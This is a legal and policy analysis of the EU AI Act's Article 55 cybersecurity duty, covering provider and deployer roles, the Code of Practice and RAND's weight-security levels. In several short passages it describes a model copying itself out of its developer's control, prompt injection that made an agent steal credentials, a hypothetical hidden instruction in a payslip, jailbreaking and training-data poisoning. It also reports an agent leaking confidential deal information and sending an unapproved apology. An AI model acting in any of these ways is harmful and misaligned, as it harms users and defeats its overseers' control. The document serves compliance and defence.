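# Cybersecurity duties for AI models with systemic risk under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and how they divide responsibility between model providers and the firms that use them

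## The law, and how to tell which role a firm holds

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as hiring or lending, but one chapter regulates the large models that many products run on. Article 55, in that chapter, applies only to the most capable of these models. The companies that supply them must, among other things, ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the computers that hold them.

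Model providers owe the Article 55 cybersecurity duty to the public authorities. The European Commission enforces it through its AI Office, which supervises the providers. A bank that runs its customer service on such a model is not part of that relationship, but it still answers to its own financial supervisor for the technology it buys. The bank's own duties, and what it may expect of others, depend first on which role the Act gives it.

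### Models and systems

A model, in the Act's sense, is the trained component. A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and the structure that uses them to turn input into output. An AI system is the working product around the model. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. For example, a bank's assistant for loan officers is a system that includes a login page, a store of the bank's documents, rules about who may see what, and a model, usually one developed by another company.

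A model counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and other firms can build it into their own products. Because this is hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

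The Act classifies AI systems by their use and models by their capability. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan among the "high-risk" uses. A bank that scores loan applicants with a modest model is therefore still responsible for a high-risk system. The company that made a frontier model has the same duties even if a bank uses the model to tidy up meeting notes.

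### What makes a model one with systemic risk

The top class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk here means a risk that comes with the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products built on the model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. A model belongs in the class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This threshold rises as the best models improve, and the European Commission expressly declines to tie it to a fixed level. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

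In practice most cases turn on a presumption. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once the total computation used in its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a floating-point operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. For many large language models a short formula gives the approximate total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

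A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. The model uses about two to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more. So a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, and lowering this estimate by 30% would still leave it above the threshold, at about 2.5 × 10^25.

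The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. It would overstate the total for designs that use only part of the model at a time. A provider can instead calculate the total from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieved. The Commission's worked example uses an H100 chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, training the model above would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks.

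For a model near the 10^25 threshold, the presumption of systemic risk can depend on which computation counts. A provider must include fine-tuning before release and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples it discarded. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. A distilled model can therefore be very capable but fall below the threshold, in which case the presumption does not apply and the Commission has to assess its capabilities directly.

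A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. This may well be before training ends, because companies plan such runs in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Pointing to safeguards does not count, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks they address. An outside firm can seldom calculate whether a model meets the threshold, since leading developers rarely publish both figures needed, but it can ask the provider whether it has notified the Commission.

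### The four duties of Article 55

The full wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces under *Article 55*, puts four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely:

- (a) It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.
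- (b) It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, marketing or using the model.
- (c) It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay.
- (d) It must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which covers among other things the theft of the weights.

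The four duties in Article 55 apply only to the model's provider. A firm that builds the model into a product, or uses that product, owes none of them unless it has become a model provider itself.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55 does not define "adequate". Until a European technical standard exists, a provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last concerns Article 55. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) summarises the commitments in each chapter in plain language. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code on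 1 August 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary. In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It separately listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, were not listed. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign, and TechInformed quotes Meta's complaint that the Code set Europe "down the wrong path". Several of the companies not listed publish their models' weights, so a bank that hosts its own model may well rely on a developer that has not signed.

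A company's name on the list of signatories does not by itself prove a commitment on security. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk may choose whether to sign the Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories in its early report, but the list changes, so a firm that relies on a signature should check the current list and ask the provider which chapters it signed.

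A company that does not sign the Code owes the same duties. It has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets them, and the European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. How closely its measures must follow the Code is debatable. Latham & Watkins, in *EU AI Act* (2025), expects the AI Office to look for comparable measures, but points out that holding non-signatories to the Code itself would contradict its voluntary status. Signatories get a limited benefit, in that the Commission will concentrate on whether they keep to the Code and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine.

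### The timetable, and what the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Act's dates for models have not changed since it passed. The first three rows below come from the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Article 55, for models that reach the EU market from then on |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
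| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring (before the Omnibus, 2 August 2026) |

The third row may cover more models than it seems to. Once a model's main training run starts, the Commission treats everything the provider does to it as work on the same model. A 2026 update to a model released in early 2025 may therefore still fall under the 2027 deadline, even if it has a new version number. Customers can find out which deadline applies by asking when the underlying model first came onto the EU market.

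In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July. The amendments postpone the rules for high-risk systems but do not change Articles 51 to 55. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), written a few days later, repeats the August 2026 and August 2027 dates for models.

The Omnibus removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal implementing act. The legislators reasoned that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following them creates no presumption of compliance. Latham & Watkins wrote in 2025 that the endorsement gave the Code general validity, but only an implementing act could have done that. A provider's signature is evidence of compliance, but a court or regulator can still find against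 the provider.

The other change gives the AI Office sole charge of supervising systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the model and the system. The exception is when a regulated financial institution, such as a bank, provides a high-risk system. The national authorities that already oversee the institution then supervise the system.

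### Provider, downstream provider or deployer

A firm's roles depend on the model or product, so it has to work them out for each one. Mayer Brown notes that companies often hold several roles at once.

A firm's role depends first on who placed the model on the EU market. The *provider* is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and first makes it available in the EU under its own name, whether for money or free of charge and wherever the company is based. If company A pays company B to build a model and A then markets it, A is the provider. The route to market hardly matters. The European Commission's list includes access over the internet through a programming interface (an API), a public download, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, and a chatbot or phone app with the model inside. It also includes internal use, if the process is essential to a service for third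 parties or affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model to handle customers' complaints would therefore be its provider, even if it had never sold software.

The next question is who built the model into a system. A firm that does so and supplies the result is a *downstream provider*. It is responsible for the system, while the company that made the model remains responsible for the model. A firm does not always have to supply the system to others to qualify, because the Commission's guidelines also refer to a firm that puts the system "into service". A bank whose engineers connect a purchased model to its loan files and release the resulting assistant to its own staff may well be the provider of that system as well as its user. The Act entitles downstream providers to technical documentation from the model's provider and lets them complain to the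 AI Office.

Any other firm that uses an AI system under its own authority in its work is a *deployer*. A bank that buys a finished assistant from a software company and changes only its settings is only a deployer, and has no duty under Article 55. It may have other duties if the use is high-risk. Under draft guidance that Mayer Brown summarises, a product counts as high-risk if its seller presents it as broadly applicable without ruling out high-risk uses.

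### When a firm that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many firms adapt the models they buy, most commonly by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of data. The European Commission takes the view that a firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If every fine-tune created a new provider, thousands of ordinary businesses would owe the duties of a frontier developer.

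If a bank fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model above on 1 billion tokens of its own correspondence and procedures, the same formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^21 operations. That is about 0.007% of the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the original. To reach a third of the original, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, the bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, five thousand times as much text.

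If the bank cannot reasonably find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold for a model with systemic risk, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The bank's fine-tune comes to less than a thousandth of that, so the bank remains a customer on either measure.

If a firm modifies a model with systemic risk enough to become a provider, the modified model also counts as a model with systemic risk, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. This does not release the original developer from its own duties. Slaughter and May note in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that both may then need to comply.

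Computation is only a rough proxy for how much a modification changes a model's systemic risk. A short fine-tune can remove a model's trained refusals to help with dangerous requests, which plausibly changes its systemic risk a great deal while using almost no computation. The guidelines allow for this by calling the one-third figure "indicative". The Commission's *General FAQ*, which still gave the same figure in April 2026, treats it more like a fixed rule and says that most fine-tuning falls below it. The difference has no practical effect on a bank training a model on its own paperwork, but a firm that deliberately removes safeguards may still take on a provider's duties even if it uses little computation.

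It also matters who holds the weights. Customers often fine-tune a model by uploading examples through the provider's API, and the provider runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, which suggests that the original provider may count as the modifier in such cases.

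The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, although Mayer Brown gives two different dates in 2026 for them. A firm whose position depends on the one-third test should check for a revised version, because the Commission has said it may change its approach as firms spend more on modifying models.

### Three hard cases

If a bank downloads a model's published weights and runs them on its own servers, the model's developer is still the provider. Uploading a model to a public repository places it on the market, and the Commission treats the company that uploads it, not the repository's host, as the provider. An open licence does not excuse the developer from Article 55, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models with systemic risk. The bank is a deployer, and probably also the provider of any system it builds. The developer's security duty protects the bank less than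 it protects a customer who connects through an API, because the Code's security measures run only until the model's public release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary.

If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use on the EU market, anyone who builds it into a system and puts that system into service in the EU is, in the Commission's view, the model's provider. A bank could take on all the Article 55 duties this way without training a model, so its lawyers should check the licence's territorial terms before it downloads one.

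Suppose a software company licenses a model that is already on the EU market and sells access to it under its own brand, "BankMind". The better reading is that the original developer remains the provider of the model, and the vendor is at most the provider of the system it sells. Although the vendor's name is on the product, the vendor neither developed the model nor had it developed, and placing on the market means the *first* making available, which has already happened. The Commission's guidelines contain no example of plain rebranding, so this reading rests on the definitions alone. The vendor would be the model's provider if it had commissioned the model and been the first to market it, and might be if it had retrained the model heavily. A customer cannot tell these situations apart from the outside, so it should require the vendor to name the underlying model and its developer in writing.

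*A cloud platform that resells access.* Large cloud companies offer other developers' models alongside their own, through the same interface and on the same bill. The Commission lists cloud services among its examples of a route to market, and by analogy with the repository, the developer who uses that route is the provider. The platform is the provider of the models it makes itself. A bank that switches from a third party's model to the platform's own therefore changes which company owes the Article 55 duty, even though its contract and invoice may look the same. The platform could also become a provider by modifying someone else's model, but the ordinary adjustments that make a model cheaper to run would use far less than the threshold of a third of the model's training computation.

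### DORA

Banks and other financial firms are also subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has governed technology risk in the EU's financial sector since January 2025. It covers "financial entities", which include banks, insurers and investment firms, and holds them responsible to their supervisors for the technology they buy as well as what they build. DORA and the AI Act use "provider" differently. Under DORA, an "ICT third-party service provider" is any company that supplies digital or data services to a financial entity. This includes a cloud platform that only resells a model, even though the platform is not the model's provider under the AI Act. The European Supervisory Authorities, one each for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, can designate the most important of these suppliers as "critical" and oversee them directly. Even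 then, the bank remains responsible to its supervisor, whichever company owes the duty under Article 55.

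## What the cybersecurity duty protects and what it leaves out

A single clause, Article 55(1)(d), requires providers to give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity protection. Most of the detail is in recital 115, which the European Commission's *Recital 115* page reproduces. Recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law, are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

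### The wording, phrase by phrase

The provider must reach an "adequate" level of protection, so a successful theft does not by itself prove a breach of the duty. How high that level is remains less clear. Article 15 of the Act, on high-risk systems, calls for an "appropriate" level, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) considers whether the two words differ. A provider would be unwise to read "adequate" as "minimal", although the word suggests a minimum in ordinary English and lawmakers might have wanted only a minimum for models, whose uses are so varied that their risks are hard to define. Recital 115 uses both words in one sentence about the same measures, and the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use a single word for both. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority.

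The Code of Practice defines adequate protection by its result. Signatories commit to enough protection to keep the systemic risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must set their criteria in advance. Two signatories could therefore both comply with the Code while having rather different levels of protection.

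According to recital 114, "the model" means the trained component, whether the provider supplies it alone or inside a product. For a chatbot, the duty does not cover the login page or stored conversations unless a weakness there would give an attacker a way to reach the model. Recital 115 suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The Code's detailed measures are narrower, mainly protecting unreleased weights, with general security for the surrounding network, and none is specific to algorithms.

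"Physical infrastructure" means the machines that hold the model and the buildings they stand in. The wording does not require the provider to own them, so a provider still owes the duty when it rents space in someone else's data centre or installs a copy of a closed model on a bank's servers. Signatories of the Code must keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights, so the provider will probably set conditions on who may enter the bank's server room.

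Article 55 does not specify which stages of a model's life the cybersecurity duty covers. Recital 115 adds that protection should run "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". A provider could still argue that the duty excludes a half-trained model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Signatories to the Code, however, accept that the lifecycle includes development before release. They must also keep protecting a retired model's archived weights until they securely delete them.

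### The events it is aimed at

Recital 115 lists six events: accidental leakage, unauthorised release, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattack, unauthorised access and theft. For example, an engineer might accidentally leak the model's weights by copying them to a public folder, or an outside tester might release them without authorisation by posting them online. The Code adds "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of the provider's control. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a related danger, in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent that a developer uses internally and works through it as a trusted insider.

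Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the provider's filters and account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The provider cannot recall the copy. People who have never dealt with the provider may then be harmed, for instance if someone uses the stolen model to help prepare a cyberattack. This is why the provider owes the duty to a public authority, and why the recital ties the duty to systemic risks.

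Circumvention of safety measures, often called jailbreaking, differs somewhat from the other five because the attacker takes nothing and only gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Nolte and colleagues treat it as a cybersecurity matter under Article 55(1)(d). The Code places it under Commitment 5, on safety, while Commitment 6, on security, covers release, access and theft. This difference matters because the Code's exemption for weaker models applies only to Commitment 6.

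### What a deploying firm wants instead

If someone steals the weights of a model that a bank uses, the bank may not notice any difference. It worries more about the confidentiality of its data, outages, and people who feed false or hidden instructions to the systems it has built.

Article 55 protects the bank's data only incidentally. Securing the provider's servers protects whatever is on them, but an attacker who copies a bank's conversations and leaves the model alone has not caused the kind of harm the duty exists to prevent. The "data sets" in recital 115 might include conversations that the provider keeps for training, but the reason for protecting them would still be systemic risk rather than the bank's confidentiality. Data can also get out without a break-in. Protecting the model's weights would not have prevented a 2025 incident, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, in which a start-up's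 AI agent disclosed confidential information about a possible company acquisition to an outsider and then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

Article 55 also does not require a provider to keep its service running. The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, meaning resilient to accidental faults, but Nolte and colleagues found no such duty for general-purpose models. Overloading the service is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, but the resulting outage is hardly a risk that comes from the model's advanced capabilities. The systemic-risk duties can even cause an interruption, because signatories of the Code commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its systemic risks become unacceptable. A provider could therefore switch off a model that a bank relies on and be keeping its commitment to the AI Office.

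Protection against manipulated inputs is more mixed. The typical attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a website whose hidden text led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. A loan applicant could similarly hide instructions in a payslip for the bank's assistant to rate the application favourably. The provider's defences against jailbreaking may help, since the Code requires safety measures that hold up under deliberate attack. But the Code requires these measures to keep systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large-scale hacking, at an acceptable level, and a single bad loan does not count as a systemic risk.

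Other EU laws cover much of what is missing. The text of Article 15 is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

| Law | What it requires | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must resist manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality, and be as resilient as possible to faults. It applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring. | The provider of the system, which may be the bank |
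| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 32 | Technical and organisational security for personal data, including personal data in prompts. It does not protect business secrets that identify nobody. | The bank, and suppliers that process the data for it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of software and connected devices sold in the EU. | The manufacturer |
| NIS2 Directive | Security and continuity measures in important sectors, including cloud services and data centres, under national laws. | The companies in those sectors |
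| DORA | Resilience of a financial entity's technology, including what it buys. | The bank |

The duties in the table leave a gap for systems that are not high-risk. A bank's customer-service assistant usually falls outside Article 15, so the AI Act does not require anyone to make it resist hidden instructions. Even for high-risk systems, Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 15 poorly suited to agents, because it lists attacks at particular points, such as the training data or a single input, while an attacker can misdirect an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. A deployer of a high-risk system must take technical and organisational measures to use it according to its instructions, but has no duty under the Act to protect the underlying model from theft.

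The Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with Article 15 of the AI Act, and the 2026 Omnibus adds a paragraph to the AI Act that makes this explicit. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its conditions counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Omnibus's recitals limit this to the requirements that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers. A bank that buys such a system can ask for the declaration and check which requirements it covers.

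### Securing a model and assessing what it can do

Providers also use "cyber" for a different issue, whether their model can help people attack others. Points (a) and (b) of Article 55(1), on evaluation and systemic risk, deal with this. Under the Code, "cyber offence" is one of four risks that a signatory must always examine, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The signatory considers, for example, whether the model makes it much easier to find software vulnerabilities or write code that exploits them.

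A criminal can open an ordinary paid account and use the model to look for holes in a bank's payment system without stealing the model's weights. If the provider did too little to prevent such use, it may have failed under point (b) even if it guarded the weights perfectly. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a similar case, Anthropic's 2025 report that attackers, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used agents built on its Claude model for espionage. Conversely, a provider can test its model's hacking abilities thoroughly but store the weights carelessly.

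The two duties are connected because the more a model could help an attacker, the more damage its theft would do. The results of the assessment should therefore influence how strongly the provider protects the weights. When a provider's sales material mentions "cybersecurity testing", the bank should ask which of the two the provider means, though neither is much evidence that the bank's own data is safe.

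### Two limits in the Code

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a weaker model when a stronger one is free, and the theft leaves the public no worse off.

The Code does not explain how to compare models for this exemption. A model could be weaker overall than a downloadable one but better at finding software vulnerabilities, so its theft would still matter. The chapter's rule of interpretation supports a strict test, because signatories agree to read every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Elsewhere, to decide whether one model is as safe as another, the Code requires providers to compare benchmark scores for both general capabilities and those relevant to the particular risk. A cautious provider would make the same comparison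 here and claim the exemption only if the downloadable model is stronger on every capability that could cause serious harm.

Commitment 6 also ends when the model's own weights become publicly available for download or the provider securely deletes them. Published weights no longer need to be kept secret, but a bank may use an open-weight model through the developer's own online service, and the commitment then no longer covers the servers that run it. Taken literally, the wording would also end the commitment for a model whose weights a thief posted online, and weaker models from other companies might become exempt as well. The drafters probably did not intend this.

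### A bank that keeps an older model

Suppose a bank tested and approved a closed model for summarising loan files in 2025, and the model's provider has signed the Code. Approving a replacement would take months, so the bank keeps the old version. In late 2026 another company publishes the weights of a model that is stronger in every relevant respect. Commitment 6 then stops applying to the bank's model, although neither the bank nor the provider has done anything. Commitment 6 does not require the provider to tell its customers about the change.

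The protection may not change much, at least at first, because the provider probably keeps the old model on the same infrastructure as its newest ones, which still need full protection. But the provider could move the old model to cheaper machines with weaker controls and still comply with Commitment 6. The safety commitment, which includes resistance to jailbreaking, still applies, as do the duties to assess risks and report serious incidents.

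The exemption makes sense for the public but less so for the bank. With a copy of the exact model the bank uses, a fraudster could test thousands of doctored payslips in private, with no usage limits or logs, and submit only one that works. The stronger public model is a poorer substitute because an input that fools one model does not always fool another. If the provider holds a version trained further on the bank's own files, stealing it could also expose some of their contents, since parts of a language model's training data can be extracted from it. Such a bank needs the old model to be protected regardless of how it compares with the latest public release, and it can get that protection only by contract.

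### Whether the statutory duty survives the exemption

A model exempt from Commitment 6 can still be a model with systemic risk under the Act, for example because its training computation exceeded the threshold. Whether its provider still owes the duty in Article 55(1)(d) is open to argument.

On one reading, the Act imposes no substantive cybersecurity duty where the code's exemption applies. The Act requires "adequate" protection, which depends on the systemic risk, so if a model's theft would add no such risk, very little protection is adequate. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code, and the Commission and the AI Board endorsed this one, including its exemption. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter took a similar view of the duties in general. In a statement on the chapter's publication, they urged the Commission to declare that it interprets the obligations as covering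 only risks specific to frontier capabilities.

On the other reading, the duty still applies. Article 55(1)(d) contains no exception for weaker models, and a voluntary code cannot amend a regulation. The exemption refers only to "this Commitment". Following the Code also creates no presumption of compliance. Article 55(2) attaches that presumption to harmonised European standards, although CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code would create one. Recital 115 supports this reading too, because the assets it lists include algorithms. Comparing finished models does not show how valuable the algorithms behind them are, and a thief who took a provider's training methods might use them to build something stronger than either model.

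The second reading fits the text better, but it may not require much more of providers in practice. If the duty survives, the provider of an exempt model must still protect it adequately, but the level of protection needed for the weights may well be low. It could remain high for algorithms and for servers that also hold newer models. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must assess whether the codes of practice cover the obligations in Article 55 and publish its assessment of their adequacy, which gives it an opportunity to settle the point. Until the Commission addresses the exemption, a provider that relies on it would do well to record why its remaining protection is adequate under the Act itself.

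## Setting a security goal and choosing the controls

A provider that follows the Code carries out the cybersecurity duty in two steps. It first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security must withstand (Measure 6.1), and then chooses controls that meet the goal (Measure 6.2). The steps do not apply to a model that is exempt because a stronger one is free to download.

### Which attackers the provider must name

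The Security Goal must cover "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors". The provider must consider its model's current and expected capabilities when writing the goal.

The Code's benchmark for outsiders is a non-state external threat. Its glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines this as a hostile operation roughly comparable to one by ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on it. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

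The definition of insider threats covers senior managers, researchers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves out, as well as accidental leaks.

According to the glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, so a provider's goal would not comply with Measure 6.1 if it left out insiders or assumed a weaker criminal group. The Code does not define "other expected threat actors", and the measure does not mention states, so a provider has to defend against a foreign intelligence service only if it expects one to attack.

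### How the benchmark compares with RAND's levels

The Code names one piece of outside guidance for providers, *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. The report identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights, sorts attackers into five categories by their resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each category.

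| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million. Insiders have far less money but significant access. |
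| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, and state help such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, and access built up over decades |

The Code's definition of an outside attacker follows RAND's third category almost word for word. Both specify the same number of people, amount of time, existing infrastructure and lack of prior access, and they differ only in the currency of the one million budget. The Code's explicit minimum is therefore an SL3 attacker. RAND includes insiders in the same category because defending against them takes a comparable investment, whereas the Code lists them separately and defines them more broadly.

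*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same RAND category to model a ransomware gang that attacks a large enterprise, a kind of attacker that a bank's security team will already know.

RAND also asked its experts how likely each method of attack was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. For an attacker in the third category, the experts put the chance above 80% for tricking staff into giving access (social engineering). They put it at 60–80% for bribery and for exploiting a software flaw that nobody else has found.

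The same attacker has at most a 20% chance of getting a spy hired by the company. The estimate rises to 40–60% for the fourth category of attacker and exceeds 80% for the fifth. A provider that planned only for the Code's benchmark outsider would therefore spend much of its effort on phishing, bribes and software flaws, and little on job applicants working for a foreign intelligence service. These figures are rounded expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals.

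### What the controls do

Appendix 4 of the Code lists the controls in five groups. Each entry pairs an objective with a control that should achieve it. Three of the groups concern "unreleased" weights, which evidently means weights that the public cannot download, so a model that millions of people use through a chatbot can still have unreleased weights.

**General security.** These controls protect the company's ordinary network, where many thieves would start. Staff must log in with more than a password, and guests must use a separate network. The 802.1x protocol checks each device's identity before letting it connect. Under a "zero trust" design, the system checks every request, even one from inside the network. The provider must also filter email for phishing, restrict USB sticks and similar media, and regularly update its software.

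The Code describes some of these controls only in general terms. For example, it requires multi-factor authentication but doesn't specify the kind. RAND warns that slightly more advanced phishing can defeat the common schemes that rely on text messages or apps, and recommends physical security keys from SL2 upwards.

**Stored and moving weights.** The provider must keep a register of every place that holds the weights and have systems that raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it does not manage. It must also encrypt the weights, both in storage and in transit, with at least 256-bit security. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, far too many for any computer to try, so a thief with the encrypted file still needs the key. The provider must keep its keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to hold secrets.

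Encryption does not protect the model while it is running, because the processor ordinarily needs the unencrypted weights. The Code therefore allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It also requires, "as appropriate", confidential computing, in which the hardware runs the model in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The chip first produces signed evidence of which software is running there, a step called attestation, and the key server releases the decryption key only if the evidence is correct. The last control in the group restricts data centre access to staff who need it and requires regular inspections for intruders and unknown devices.

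**Hardened interfaces.** Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights, so they can use it through hardened interfaces instead. Customers send and receive text, and many research tasks need little more. The provider must authorise each person and program that can reach the weights and review those authorisations at least every six months. It must also check the software that touches the weights for flaws, limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces, and use methods such as a cap on outgoing data.

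A thief would need to take 200 gigabytes to steal the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier training example. This figure rests on RAND's assumption that the thief could keep only four bits of each weight, since models still perform decently at that precision. If each researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, RAND's example of a quota, a single dishonest researcher would need almost 17 years. But an intruder who controlled 50 such accounts, the number RAND gives as an example of a cap, would need only four months. RAND advises a wide safety margin, because part of a model may already be dangerous and thieves may find more efficient methods. The Code gives no figure for the limit. Some of RAND's experts considered the whole approach extremely useful, while others considered it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

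The provider must guard against insider threats, including from the model itself. It must check the background of employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably obtain, access to the weights, and train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The main control on the model is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine from which the model's code cannot reach other systems. The provider must also check training data for signs of tampering, since someone could plant material that makes the model misbehave later.

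The check on training data is probably the weakest control in the group. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes reliable detection of such material as an open research problem and today's best defences as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. The Code allows for this, because the objective is only to reduce the risk of sabotage.

**Assurance.** The last group of controls tests whether the others work. "Red teams" attack the provider's defences with its permission, and a bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws in its public systems. The provider also tests the integrity of its personnel periodically and gives outsiders a secure channel for reporting problems. It must run detection software on all networks and devices and have a security team to respond to alerts.

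### Completing the list does not guarantee the goal

Several of the Code's controls have counterparts in RAND's lists of measures for each security level, and comparing the two shows how much the Code leaves for the provider to decide.

| Subject | The Code | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored weights | At least 256-bit | 256-bit from SL2 |
| Independent outside review | Regular, if internal expertise is inadequate | Mandatory from SL2 |
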